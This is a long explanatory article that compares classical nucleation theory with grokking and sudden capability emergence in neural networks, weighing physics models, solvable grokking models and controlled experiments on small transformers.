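# Nucleation theory as an analogy for grokking and abrupt capability emergence

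## Nucleation in physics and sudden learning in neural networks

Micron-sized droplets of pure water stay liquid in the laboratory down to about −38 °C, according to *The study of atmospheric ice-nucleating particles via microfluidically generated droplets*, and clouds can supercool to −35 °C or lower. Ice is more stable than liquid water below 0 °C, but a droplet needs a first piece of ice large enough to survive before it can freeze. Small clusters of molecules form ice-like arrangements by chance and melt again, until one happens to grow past a certain size and the whole droplet quickly freezes. Physicists call this nucleation, the start of a phase change through a small seed of the new phase that survives and grows.

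Neural networks sometimes learn in a way that looks similar, with performance on a task staying flat for a long stretch of training and then rising sharply. Researchers and forum writers have used nucleation theory to explain this. Judging that explanation requires knowing what the theory predicts that other accounts of sudden change do not.

### The barrier

Supercooled water is in a metastable state, one that is stable against small disturbances although a better state exists. The reason lies in the surface of the seed. Take a sphere of the new phase with radius r. Its interior lowers the free energy (the quantity that a system at fixed temperature and pressure tends to minimise) by Δg per unit volume. Its surface, where molecules fit neither phase well, raises the free energy by γ per unit area. Together:

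ΔG(r) = 4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³Δg

For small r the squared term dominates, so growth costs free energy and the seed tends to dissolve. For large r the cubed term dominates and growth is downhill. Setting the derivative, 8πrγ − 4πr²Δg, to zero gives the size at the top of the hill, and putting that size back into the formula gives the height:

r* = 2γ/Δg

ΔG* = 16πγ³/(3Δg²)

A seed of radius r* is the critical nucleus, about equally likely to grow or shrink. The height ΔG* is the free-energy barrier that random thermal motion has to carry a seed over. The chance of that falls off as exp(−ΔG*/kT), where T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and kT is roughly the thermal energy available to one molecule.

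Water vapour at 298 K shows how steep this exponential is. The surface tension γ is 0.072 N/m, and each molecule in the liquid occupies a volume v of about 3.0 × 10⁻²⁹ m³. Supersaturation measures how far conditions favour the new phase. For a vapour, it is the ratio S of the actual pressure to the pressure at which vapour and liquid would be in equilibrium, and Δg = (kT/v) ln S. At S = 4, the critical droplet has a radius of 0.76 nm and contains about 60 molecules, and the barrier is 42 kT. At S = 3, the critical droplet contains about 120 molecules and the barrier is 67 kT. This 25 kT difference changes the exponential factor about 6.6 × 10¹⁰-fold. If a droplet took one second to appear at S = 4, the exponential alone would increase the wait at S = 3 to about two thousand years.

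The thermodynamics comes from the American physicist J. Willard Gibbs, whose *On the Equilibrium of Heterogeneous Substances* (1878) gave both formulas with a difference of pressures in place of Δg. He showed that the energy gained from the interior of a critical droplet always offsets two-thirds of the energy needed to form its surface, so the barrier is the remaining third. He proposed this barrier as a measure of how stable the old phase is. He also warned that the result holds in practice only when r* is large enough for the droplet to count as a piece of ordinary matter, which later work confirmed. *The Second Gibbs Paradox* (Frenkel, 2025) points out that Gibbs described the critical nucleus, an unstable equilibrium, but apparently never mentioned the process of nucleation, and he did not give a rate for it.

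### From a barrier to a waiting time

The rate came half a century later. Clouet (2010), in *Modeling of Nucleation Processes*, credits the first version to Volmer, Weber and Farkas in 1927 and the standard one to Becker and Döring in 1935. In the Becker–Döring picture, clusters change size by one molecule at a time. A single molecule may join a cluster of i molecules, or a cluster may shed one. Hingant and Yvinec (2016), in *Deterministic and Stochastic Becker-Döring equations*, write the net flow from size i to size i + 1 as

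J_i = a_i c_1 c_i − b_{i+1} c_{i+1}

Here c_i is the concentration of clusters of size i, c_1 is the concentration of single molecules, a_i is the attachment coefficient, and b_{i+1} is the rate at which a cluster of size i + 1 loses a molecule. In a steady state, the net flow is the same at every cluster size, and this flow is the nucleation rate.

The coefficients still contain the barrier, because small clusters have sharply curved surfaces and shed molecules more easily. A typical choice for three dimensions is b_i = a_i(z + q/i^(1/3)), where z is the concentration of single molecules that would just keep a very large cluster in balance and q sets the strength of the surface effect. A cluster gains molecules faster than it loses them only if c_1 exceeds z + q/i^(1/3), or equivalently if i exceeds (q/(c_1 − z))³. This threshold is the critical nucleus, derived here without using free energy.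 The kinetic version requires only a list of gain and loss rates, which makes it attractive for systems that have no temperature in the physicist's sense.

With some approximations the flow equation yields the classical rate law:

nucleation rate = sites × attachment rate × Zeldovich factor × exp(−ΔG*/kT)

The sites are the places where a nucleus could form, and the attachment rate is how often a critical cluster gains a molecule. The Zeldovich factor corrects for clusters that reach the top of the barrier and then fall back. The top is nearly flat, so clusters there gain and lose molecules almost at random. For the water droplet at supersaturation 4, the factor is about 0.035 and the flat stretch is about 32 molecules wide, roughly half the size of the critical nucleus. The 1927 version lacked this correction and gave rates that were too high.

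A measured nucleation delay can contain both a random wait and a fairly regular build-up, and both matter for any comparison with learning. Under constant conditions, nucleation is a rare random event whose probability doesn't depend on how long a sample has already waited, so identical samples nucleate at different times, and those times follow an exponential distribution. A slow process with little randomness would give identical samples nearly identical waits. The build-up happens at the start, because small clusters need time to accumulate after sudden cooling. Clouet notes that clusters left over from an earlier state shorten this incubation period.

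### Impurities, seeds and the spinodal

Most nucleation outside the laboratory is heterogeneous, meaning it starts on a surface or impurity. A droplet on a surface is only part of a sphere, so it needs less new interface. This multiplies the barrier by (2 + cos θ)(1 − cos θ)²/4, where θ is the angle at which the droplet meets the surface. At 90° the factor is one half. In the example above, that would cut the barrier from 42 kT to 21 kT and raise the exponential factor more than a billionfold, so a few specks of dust can contribute more to nucleation than all the clean vapour around them. Impurities are also why ordinary water freezes well above −38 °C.

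Seeding supplies a ready-made piece of the new phase. A piece larger than the critical nucleus grows immediately, while a smaller one tends to dissolve. Few other theories of abrupt change predict this size threshold, which experimenters can look for.

Nucleation occurs in first-order transitions, which are discontinuous phase changes in which both phases can coexist and the old one can persist past the transition point. *Brief Overview of Ice Nucleation* gives familiar cases in which vapours do not condense, or liquids do not freeze or boil, even after passing the temperature at which they should. This produces hysteresis, meaning that a sample's phase depends on its history. At −10 °C, for example, water may be liquid if it was cooled from a higher temperature and ice if it was warmed from a lower one.

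Under extreme enough conditions, the barrier disappears. The boundary where this happens is called the spinodal. Suppose a mixture of composition x has free energy G(x), and a small fluctuation makes one region slightly richer in an ingredient and another slightly poorer. The free energy changes in proportion to the second derivative G″(x). Where G″ is positive, the fluctuation decays, and only a large, local fluctuation, called a nucleus, can start the phase change. Where G″ is negative, every such small fluctuation lowers the free energy, so fluctuations can grow throughout the material at once. The classical formula doesn't capture this limit, because the barrier it gives stays above zero for any finite Δg. In *Nucleation in a Two-Component Incompressible Fluid* (1959), Cahn and Hilliard treated the nucleus as non-uniform and found that the work of forming it falls continuously to zero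 at the spinodal.

When plotted, growth beyond the spinodal can also look like a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, because it starts from tiny fluctuations and is roughly exponential at first. This growth involves no seed or rare event, so a late, sharp rise is not by itself evidence of nucleation.

### How accurate the theory is

Nucleation rates are hard to predict accurately because they depend exponentially on the free-energy barrier. Iland, Wölk and colleagues (2007) measured droplet formation in argon vapour between 42 and 58 K and found rates that differed from the classical prediction by 16 to 26 orders of magnitude. The error is smaller under milder conditions. *Classical theory of nucleation applied to condensation of a Lennard-Jones fluid* (2024) cites simulations at supersaturations of about 1.6 in which the theory overestimates the rate by two to four orders of magnitude.

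The theory appears to work much better for water. Heist and Reiss (1973) measured water's critical supersaturation, the level at which droplets begin to appear in a cloud chamber. It varied with temperature about as the theory predicts, with the whole curve shifted by about 8%. Part of the contrast comes from comparing thresholds rather than rates. In the worked example, raising the supersaturation by 8%, from 4 to 4.32, multiplies the exponential factor in the rate by more than seventy, so a theory can predict the threshold well and still be far off on the rate.

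Some of the agreement for water also seems to be luck. Afzalifar, Shields and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Free Energy of Small Water Clusters*, argue that classical nucleation theory gets both the size of the critical cluster and its surface energy wrong, and that the errors partly cancel. For a pair of water molecules, the real free energy is only about half the predicted value. The predicted rates appear too low below roughly 250 K and too high above it. For nucleation on impurities, *Temperature Dependence in Heterogeneous Nucleation* reports cases where even the sign of the temperature trend differs from the classical prediction. The usual conclusion that the theory captures trends is therefore safer for supersaturation than for temperature.

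The theory's weak point, which Gibbs flagged, is that it treats a few dozen molecules as a small lump of bulk material. Beneduce, Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *A Falsifiability Test for Classical Nucleation Theory*, tested this by simulating a liquid that can freeze into three crystal forms with the same bulk and surface free energies. The theory predicts equal nucleation rates for all three. In one set of 600 runs, 43 produced one form, 15 another and none the third. The favoured crystal was the one whose local order the liquid already resembled. Adjusting γ or Δg cannot correct the prediction, because the three forms share both values.

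Some discrepancies in the field do not come from the theory. In hard-sphere colloids, suspensions of tiny plastic balls that serve as model atoms, measured and simulated nucleation rates differ by more than ten orders of magnitude. Kürten, Castagnède and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing down the cause of the hard-sphere nucleation discrepancy*, tracked the balls under a microscope and found that the free energies of clusters below the critical size matched simulation to within about one kT. This reduces the number of possible causes, but the cause is still unknown.

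If the theory's numerical predictions are this unreliable for argon, we should not expect them to carry over to a neural network. The qualitative predictions are more likely to carry over. These are that waiting times are random, that the nucleation rate depends steeply on supersaturation, that a seed must reach a critical size to keep growing, and that the old state can persist after it stops being stable.

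### Training, circuits and grokking

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on a set of training examples. The standard method, gradient descent, calculates how to change each weight slightly to lower the loss, then makes those changes. Using all the examples at every step takes a lot of computation, so practitioners usually use a small random batch each time, which is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each batch gives a slightly different direction, and the resulting randomness is called SGD noise. It tends to increase with step size and decrease with batch size. Some theorists treat this noise as analogous to thermal motion.

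Researchers who examine trained networks sometimes find circuits that nobody programmed. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one computation, such as continuing a repeated phrase by looking up what came next the first time. In most versions of the analogy, nucleation corresponds to the formation of a circuit.

The best-known case of delayed learning is grokking, in which a network suddenly succeeds on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in tables of arithmetic operations, such as division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. The network saw part of the table and had to supply the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol that gave no indication of its order or size. In one run, the network had nearly all the training entries right within a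 thousand steps, but its answers on the missing entries remained poor. Most practitioners would have stopped training then and concluded that the network had memorised the table. When training continued, accuracy on the missing entries also rose to nearly perfect, after close to a million steps.

Accuracy on unseen examples serves here as an order parameter, a number that is low in the old phase and high in the new one. Like a freezing droplet, it changes quickly after a long wait. One run cannot establish whether a barrier causes the wait, but many runs from different random starts would at least show how much the waiting times vary.

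### Jumps in time and jumps across scale

Writers on AI describe jumps in two kinds of graph as "sudden". The first plots one network's performance against training steps. The second compares finished models of different sizes, and shows an ability that appears only in the large ones. Each point on the second is a separately trained network, so the graph doesn't show any network changing over time. Nucleation theory describes how long it takes for a new phase to start forming, so it applies directly only to the first kind of graph.

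Nucleation could indirectly help explain the graph of ability against model size, much as it helps explain the critical supersaturation of water. That threshold looks sharp because the waiting time for a droplet falls so steeply with supersaturation that droplets form well within the experiment just above the threshold and practically never just below it. Suppose the waiting time for some circuit to form fell just as steeply with model size, and every model trained for the same number of steps. The ability that depends on the circuit would then seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. But a smaller model should also acquire it if trained for long enough, and near the threshold some runs should succeed while others that differ only in their random seeds fail.

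Without evidence of that kind, we can learn little about nucleation from a jump in performance between model sizes. The larger network may be able to perform a computation that doesn't fit in the smaller one, or a pass-or-fail test may make steady improvement look like a step. Raising a vapour's supersaturation from 3 to 4 doesn't change the substance, but a model ten times larger is a different system and has usually been trained on more data.

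## Theory: what in a network could play the part of a nucleus

Applying nucleation theory to a network requires identifying what corresponds to the seed, the driving force, the surface energy and the thermal noise. Informal versions of the analogy include a seed and a source of noise but mostly omit the surface energy. Several formal models include a surface energy term but leave out time.

### Crystals and precipitates

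Jonas Hallgren's forum post *Have You Tried Thinking About It As Crystals?* (2025) starts from shard theory, according to which a trained network has several decision-making habits, called shards, each active in its own contexts. Hallgren proposes that shards form as crystals do. Early features act as nucleation sites, shards grow by taking over nearby parts of the network, and incompatible shards meet at a grain boundary, the flawed seam between crystals in a metal. In this analogy, fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model towards a narrower goal, is like reheating that melts the surface but leaves the deep structure frozen.

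Most of this redescribes facts practitioners already knew, such as that early training constrains later training and that aggressive fine-tuning can erase abilities. The post also makes two predictions, that inconsistent behaviour should cluster at grain boundaries and that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) might work by targeting them. But testing either one requires a way to find boundaries without looking for inconsistent behaviour, and Hallgren doesn't offer one. The post's glossary pairs energy with loss and temperature with learning rate or noise, but it has no entry for surface tension, supersaturation or critical size, so nobody could use it to calculate a waiting time.

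*Deep Learning and Precipitation Reactions*, a LessWrong post by a mathematician working in a quantum chemistry lab, draws a more specific analogy, between circuit formation and a precipitation reaction. When silver nitrate and sodium chloride solutions mix, silver chloride forms small clusters, the clusters grow, and the solid then slowly rearranges into better crystals. In the post's account, circuits form in three corresponding stages. In seeding, weak detectors of patterns in the data appear by chance. In amplification, the detectors that reduce the loss most strengthen fastest. In cleanup, weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, removes the leftovers.

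The timing makes it hard to explain grokking this way. A supercooled droplet stays liquid for a long time because no seed has survived yet, whereas the post describes quick seeding near the start of training. A grokking network would then have its seeds throughout the plateau. Many weak starts growing at once, with the strongest pulling ahead, looks more like growth beyond the spinodal, where there is no barrier. The post also likens grokking to a runaway rearrangement, which puts the delay in a different stage from nucleation.

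The most concrete argument in *Deep Learning and Precipitation Reactions* concerns warm-up, the practice of starting with a small learning rate (the size of each training step) and raising it gradually. The paper treats learning rate divided by batch size as an effective temperature. It argues that critical nuclei are larger at higher temperatures, so a cool start lets fragile early structure survive. This temperature dependence is correct for freezing. In the formula for the critical radius, r* = 2γ/Δg, Δg is roughly proportional to the number of degrees below the melting point, so a critical ice nucleus at −10 °C has about twice the radius of one at −20 °C.

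The analogy is weaker when applied to networks. Temperature changes how much more stable ice is than water, but the learning rate changes only the noise, not the loss of any possible circuit. Noise both breaks up seeds and carries them over barriers, so the analogy could equally have justified starting with a high learning rate. Warm-up was also already standard practice, and the post gives the usual reason for it, that early updates are unstable. A new prediction would be that a larger batch early in training can replace warm-up, since it also lowers the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

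### A free energy without a clock

Some versions of the crystal analogy go further and hold that singular learning theory has already shown networks crossing barriers at a rate proportional to exp(−ΔF/T), the Arrhenius law of chemical kinetics. The podcast episode AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) introduces the theory as one of Bayesian statistics, broad enough to cover deep networks. A Bayesian learner doesn't follow a path through training. It spreads its belief over all possible weights and narrows it as examples arrive. To each region of possible weights the theory assigns a free energy, approximately

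F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of examples, L is the average loss at the region's best point, and λ, the learning coefficient, is roughly an effective number of parameters. The learner favours the region with the lowest F. If an elaborate solution has a loss 0.01 lower and a λ 5 higher than a simple one, the simple solution has the lower F until n reaches about 4,200. Beyond that, the learner favours the elaborate solution.

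That is a phase transition in a reasonable sense, but the formula doesn't include training steps or give a rate. *Deep Learning and Precipitation Reactions* takes the Arrhenius law from large-deviation theory, the mathematics of rare events in noisy systems. Applying the law to training requires an added assumption about the noise. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, compares singular learning theory to a phase diagram, which shows the preferred phase but not how long it takes to form. Another forum post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argues that finite size and high dimension limit how well the theory fits real networks. It describes the successful experiments in this area as thermodynamic interpretations of machine learning rather than confirmations of the theory.

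### Solvable models of grokking

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derive a first-order transition from the equations of a network. In one of their two models, a "student" network learns a cubic rule from examples. Their order parameter is the overlap between a neuron's weights and the weights that define the rule, and their control parameter is

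u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN)

with n training examples, d inputs, N neurons, noise of variance σ², and σ_a² setting the typical size of the output weights. In their main example the transition comes at u ≈ 30.2. Since u grows with the square of n, a network sitting at u = 20 would need about 23% more examples to reach it. Doubling the noise variance would cut u to a quarter.

Below the transition, every neuron's overlap fluctuates around zero. At the transition, a second state appears in which a neuron has learned the rule, and over a range of u some neurons are in each state. Rubin and colleagues call the neurons that have learned the rule droplets, after the droplets that form in compressed vapour. With still more data, all the neurons learn the rule. The same sequence appears in their second model, which learns modular addition.

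Rubin and colleagues assume that training has reached equilibrium and calculate which state is favoured, so their theory predicts a jump as the amount of data increases, but not how long training takes to reach it. One of their approximations also removes the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking, although they find the same changes in neurons when they train networks on finite datasets, where the gap does appear. Converted neurons are also unusual droplets, because each one reduces the remaining error and so weakens the pull on the other neurons, much as condensation lowers the pressure in a sealed vessel. Nothing in the model corresponds to a droplet growing at its edge.

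Time is central in Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, where it serves as the control parameter. In their simplest model, positive examples lie above ε on a line and negative ones below −ε. The network is a single movable boundary b, and gradient descent without noise slides it exponentially towards the average x̄ of the training inputs. Test error vanishes once b enters the empty gap. Without regularisation (penalties on large weights), this takes a time

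t = log[(b(0) − x̄)/(ε − x̄)]

With ε = 0.1 and b(0) = 1, the test error reaches zero at t ≈ 2.3 if x̄ is 0 and at t ≈ 9.1 if x̄ is 0.0999. If x̄ is above 0.1, the error never reaches zero. Different random datasets therefore give a broad distribution of grokking times, which Žunkovič and Ilievski calculate exactly, along with the probability of grokking at all.

They classify the transition as second-order, meaning continuous. Near the end, the test error falls to zero in proportion to the time remaining, so the critical exponent in this model is 1. The model has no barrier and no seed. It also leaves out feature learning, which they regard as crucial to real grokking. The model does show that a spread of waiting times across runs is not evidence of nucleation if the runs used different data. An informative test for nucleation would fix the dataset and the starting weights and vary only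 the order of the batches. In this model, every such run would take the same time.

Lubana and colleagues offer percolation, a threshold in connectivity, as a rival explanation. When links are placed at random among many points, all clusters stay small as long as each point has fewer than one link on average. Just past that threshold, one giant cluster appears, which holds about 18% of the points at an average of 1.1 links and 58% at 1.5. If the points are pieces of knowledge and the links are associations a network has learned, the network can't gain an ability that combines distant pieces until the giant cluster forms. The onset is sharp even though the links accumulate steadily. Whether the cluster exists depends only on which links are present, not on the order in which they arrived, so percolation of this kind has no critical seed and no hysteresis.

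### Dong's rate law

Dong tries to supply the missing rate, in a form deliberately close to the classical one:

J = N · ν · σ(c) · exp(−βK) − D

J is the rate at which a circuit forms. N counts the sites where its missing parts could form, such as attention heads (components of a language model that fetch information from earlier in the text) that don't yet have another function. ν is how often attempts to form the circuit occur during training. σ(c) is the supersaturation, which depends on the share c of relevant training data and is zero below a floor c₀. K is the number of parts that still have to form, β is how much each one hinders formation, and D is the rate at which training undoes the circuit.

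The exponential comes from multiplying probabilities. If a circuit brings no benefit until all its parts are in place, training doesn't preserve partial success, and the missing parts must align in the same attempt. If each aligns independently one time in ten, two align together once in a hundred attempts and four once in ten thousand. Dong's premise holds exactly for parity tasks, where the network has to learn whether a hidden set of K bits contains an odd number of ones. Knowing all but one of those bits gives no information about the answer.

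This barrier has a different origin from the classical one, which arises because a cluster's surface raises its free energy while its volume lowers it. At a supersaturation of 4, a water cluster of a hundred molecules is already past the critical size, so further growth lowers its free energy. But a four-part circuit with three parts in place still provides no benefit, so in this picture the critical nucleus is the whole circuit.

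Supersaturation also enters Dong's formula differently. In the classical formula it is inside the exponential, so small changes in it had a large effect on the water droplet. In Dong's it multiplies the exponential, through a factor σ(c) that grows as (c − c₀)^0.62 on the measured values. The rate of formation therefore changes abruptly at the floor, c₀, but rather gently above it, where doubling the distance from the floor speeds up formation by about half.

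The size of the barrier depends on β, which Dong puts at 2.4 or more for a parity task and at about 0.23 for Pythia, a family of public language models. With β = 0.23, four missing parts slow formation by a factor of 2.5, which is hardly a barrier in the same sense as the water droplet's 42 kT. Dong's explanation is that real circuits assemble in stages, because many of their parts are useful on their own, and only a small, guided last step needs joint alignment. That seems plausible, but nucleation would then explain little in those models.

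Nucleation is also not the only theory that predicts a learning time exponential in K. Learning theorists derived one for parity from the difficulty of searching among combinations. Dong notes that work on parity also shows that with large batches a network can steadily amplify a faint signal, which makes the delay long but nearly the same in every run. The delay is random only if noise dominates the search. For real networks, Dong has to assume that training explores its surroundings thoroughly before the circuit forms, and acknowledges that this is unproved.

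### A critical size for a circuit

The closest thing to a critical nucleus in Dong's theory comes from a separate equation. Let φ be the completeness of a circuit, from 0 to 1, defined as the product of how far each of its parts is in place. Then

dφ/dt = cG(φ) − rφ

The relevant data build the circuit at rate cG(φ), and the rest of the data break it down at rate rφ. In Dong's simplified attention model, each part strengthens only to the extent that the others are already present, so for small φ, G scales as φ^(2−1/K), which shrinks faster than φ as φ approaches zero. A nearly empty circuit therefore always decays, because the loss outweighs the gain. G returns to zero at φ = 1, since a network that already answers correctly has no error left to learn from.

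For two parts, take G = φ^1.5(1 − φ). The factor (1 − φ) is an illustrative choice, and r stays fixed here although in Dong's model it falls somewhat as c rises. Gain and loss balance where

√φ(1 − φ) = r/c

The left side peaks at φ = 1/3 with a value of 0.385. Below c ≈ 2.6r there is no balance point above zero, and no circuit can persist. At c = 3r there are two. Circuits less than about 16% complete decay, and those above it grow to about 55%. Since φ is a product, 16% means that each of the two parts is roughly 40% in place. More relevant data lower the threshold and raise the final level:

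| Relevant data, c | Circuits decay below | Circuits grow to |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5r | always decay | – |
| 3r | 16% | 55% |
| 4r | 7% | 70% |
| 6r | 3% | 82% |

This threshold shrinks as the drive increases, much as a critical nucleus should. The equation also gives hysteresis, because an existing circuit survives anywhere above 2.6r, while a network without one can stay at zero. However, the equation has no spinodal, because the threshold never reaches zero, however large c becomes.

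The threshold fits awkwardly with the rate law, though. If noise of constant strength had to push φ up to the threshold, the barrier at c = 4r would be about a quarter of its height at 3r, and the waiting time would depend steeply on the data, as in the classical theory. But the exponent βK does not contain c. Dong remarks that the barrier shrinks with drive, but in the rate law the effect of the data is in σ(c). The threshold and the exponential are two separate models of circuit formation, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

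### Networks have no surface

A network has no evident space in which a circuit could have an edge like a droplet's, and nobody has identified a quantity that corresponds to surface tension. A commenter on Hallgren's post added that a crystal grows by using up its solution, whereas a mind can build the same fact into several structures at once. Dong's theory partly addresses this difference, since training on other data uses up uncommitted heads.

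The lack of space affects the size of the barrier. In a mean-field model, where everything interacts with everything, the probability of finding the system at a value Φ of its order parameter falls off as exp(−d·S(Φ)), as Rubin and colleagues explain in their introduction to the physics. Here d measures the size of the system, and S does not depend on d. Any hump in S between two states therefore becomes a barrier proportional to d. If the chance of crossing is one in a billion for one system, it is one in a billion billion for a system twice as large. In ordinary nucleation, the barrier does not grow with the system because only a small region has to convert. A lake has the same barrier as a thimble of water, but more places for nucleation to start.

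Rubin and colleagues study mean-field networks, where d is the number of inputs, and note that a droplet has no spatial meaning in them. Real networks may fall somewhere between this case and a system with many separate nucleation sites. If separate attention heads can each contain a circuit, they could serve as sites even though nothing inside a head resembles a surface. Making a network larger should shorten the wait if it adds sites, but lengthen it enormously if everything must change together.

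Temperature is the other doubtful entry in the mapping. Thermal motion is equally strong in all directions and continues when a molecule reaches a low-energy position, whereas SGD noise is much stronger in some directions than others and weakens where the gradients shrink. Dong concludes that neither learning rate nor batch size works as a temperature, which contradicts the warm-up argument in *Deep Learning and Precipitation Reactions*. On Dong's account, the learning rate sets the speed and the data mix supplies the driving force.

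No single prediction distinguishes nucleation from all the alternative explanations. A critical size would count against percolation and a blind search for the right combination of parts, and a rate proportional to the number of sites would count against a mean-field transition. Finding both in the same circuit would be much stronger evidence for nucleation than finding either alone.

| Prediction of nucleation | What it would mean in a network | Rival accounts that share it |
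|---|---|---|
| Random, memoryless waiting | Runs that differ only in batch order have exponentially distributed waiting times | Blind search; mean-field transitions driven by noise |
| Rate proportional to sites | Twice as many available heads, half the wait | Blind search in parallel |
| Critical size | Partial circuits decay below a threshold and grow above it | Mean-field first-order transitions |
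| Seeding | A transplanted piece of a circuit removes the wait, if it is large enough | Nearly all predict some head start; only mean-field first-order transitions share the size threshold |
| Hysteresis | A circuit survives on a share of data too low to create it in reasonable time | Mean-field first-order transitions |
| Steep dependence on drive | A little more relevant data shortens the wait greatly | Mean-field transitions; percolation shares the sharp threshold but not the waiting time |

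## Controlled experiments on small networks

### What happens during the plateau

A flat test score could mean that nothing is changing inside a network, or that a circuit is growing but doesn't yet affect the answers. To see which happens during grokking, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) looked inside a network in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks used in current language models, to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. It quickly fitted the training pairs, but its accuracy on the rest rose only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

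The trained network turns each number into an angle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles and wrapping around after 112 happens automatically. It does this at five frequencies. For each candidate answer c, it adds five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), with a different w for each frequency. The terms all equal 1 when c is correct and partly cancel otherwise. Removing these five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

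Nanda and colleagues used the frequencies to define two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss with only the five key frequencies kept, and it measures how well the circuit works on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with those five removed, and it measures how well the network could still do by memorisation. Both changed smoothly during the plateau, well before test accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the training pairs, then built the circuit, and finally lost its memorised answers to weight decay, which is when test accuracy jumped.

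This is strong evidence against the view that the plateau is pure waiting. In a supercooled droplet, the wait is long and growth is brief, whereas here growth takes up much of the plateau. Training also used every example at every step, so no SGD noise could have carried the network over a barrier. The sequence seems to fit the precipitation analogy better, with its early seeds, amplification and cleanup. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports similar but partly overlapping stages for group operations other than modular addition.

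A chance event early in training could still have determined which frequencies grew, but it would not explain the long delay. The measures are also limited in practice because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, researchers usually derive them from a finished circuit and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes a measure based on how evenly a network's internal activity spreads over different directions, which could give advance warning. If such a measure can reliably predict when the jump will happen, the wait is not memoryless.

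### Comparing tasks of different sizes

Either a phase transition or a rapid but smooth change could produce a steep curve in a single system, so physicists compare systems of different sizes. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for modular addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, treating the modulus p as the system size. They trained transformers on 15% to 80% of the addition table for 13 primes from 53 to 251, with 50 random seeds for each combination of prime and training fraction. Their order parameter is high when a few directions account for most of the variation in the network's internal activity.

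The change became steeper as p grew. At a phase transition, one statistic should have the same value for every size, and it did at a training share of about 39%. Bi and colleagues then examined how much the order parameter varied between seeds. The peak in this variation should keep growing with p at a phase transition but level off in a smooth crossover. They compared formulas for these two patterns using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores how well a formula fits, with a penalty for extra parameters. Continued growth scored better by 11.4 points, and by 16.8 in a follow-up with six primes up to 397.

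Both formulas have two parameters, so the gap comes entirely from how well each one fits. With six primes, a gap of 16.8 means that the levelling-off formula left about 16 times as much squared error. That is a clear difference in fit, but Bi and colleagues tested only one simple form of smooth crossover.

To find out whether the transition was first-order, they used a version of the Binder cumulant,

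U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²)

where m is the order parameter and the angle brackets denote an average over seeds. Near a first-order transition, some seeds should end up in the new phase and others in the old one, which can make U negative. If a fifth of the seeds had m = 1 and the rest had m = 0, for instance, U would be −0.67. In the 13-prime sweep, the minimum of U extrapolated to about zero for infinitely large p. In the follow-up it extrapolated to −0.67 ± 0.11, after turning negative at the two largest primes.

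However, the distribution of the order parameter across seeds at those primes had a single peak, with no sign of two coexisting phases. Bi and colleagues therefore leave the order of the transition unresolved. Even clear coexistence would have shown only that nucleation was possible, because they measured each network's state late in training, not how it got there.

### Looking for a barrier

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) searched for a barrier by estimating entropy, defined as the logarithm of the volume of weight space that gives a particular training loss and test accuracy. If networks had to pass through a bottleneck to generalise, few weight settings would combine a low training loss with intermediate test accuracy, so entropy would dip between the memorising and generalising states.

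Ordinary random sampling would almost never reach the rarer settings. Zhang and colleagues instead used Wang–Landau molecular dynamics, which moves a network through weight space and tallies how often it visits each combination of loss and accuracy. The tally is used to push the network away from combinations it has visited often. Once the network visits all combinations about equally, the tally gives their relative entropies. For addition modulo 67, this took 60 million updates.

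Zhang and colleagues found that generalising weight settings took up far more volume than memorising ones, with no dip in entropy blocking the way between them. They compare the memorising network to a glass, a liquid cooled so quickly that its molecules get stuck before they can form a crystal. When the training loss is tiny, the gradients are tiny too, so the network drifts only slowly towards the larger region. Fixing the overall size of the weights largely removed the delay and kept training close to the maximum-entropy path, as this explanation predicts.

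The result counts against the first-order transition that Rubin and colleagues derived, although their networks and data were different. There could still be a barrier that a map of only loss and accuracy doesn't show, because two networks with the same values of both can be far apart in weight space. Test accuracy is a particularly doubtful coordinate because it stays low while the circuit is growing.

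Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, started with a deep linear network, where theory predicts barriers. The network multiplies its input by three weight matrices in a row and had to learn a stronger and a weaker correlation in the data. A penalty on large weights creates the barrier, because the first small steps towards learning a correlation increase the penalty more than they reduce the error.

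The network learned both correlations in about 10 epochs when it started from random weights. To trap it, Ersoy and Wiesner first trained it with a penalty strong enough to stop it learning the weaker correlation, and then reduced the penalty. The network remained in its old state for about 5,500 epochs before abruptly learning the weaker correlation. A network trapped without either correlation learned them one at a time, over more than 10,000 epochs. This closely resembles supercooling, but the experimenters engineered the trap, and networks that started from random weights did not get trapped.

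In another run, they gave a trapped network only 25 training examples and reproduced the usual gap between training and test error, which closed after about 1,500 epochs. They list a batch size of 64 for this run, so unless they drew examples repeatedly, every update would have used the whole training set and there would have been no SGD noise to cause the escape.

In these experiments, the main evidence that noise drives the escape is its timing. If noise has an effective temperature proportional to η/B, where η is the learning rate and B the batch size, the logarithm of the escape time should increase linearly with B/η. A linear fit across five learning rates, with 50 seeds each, had an R² of 0.991.

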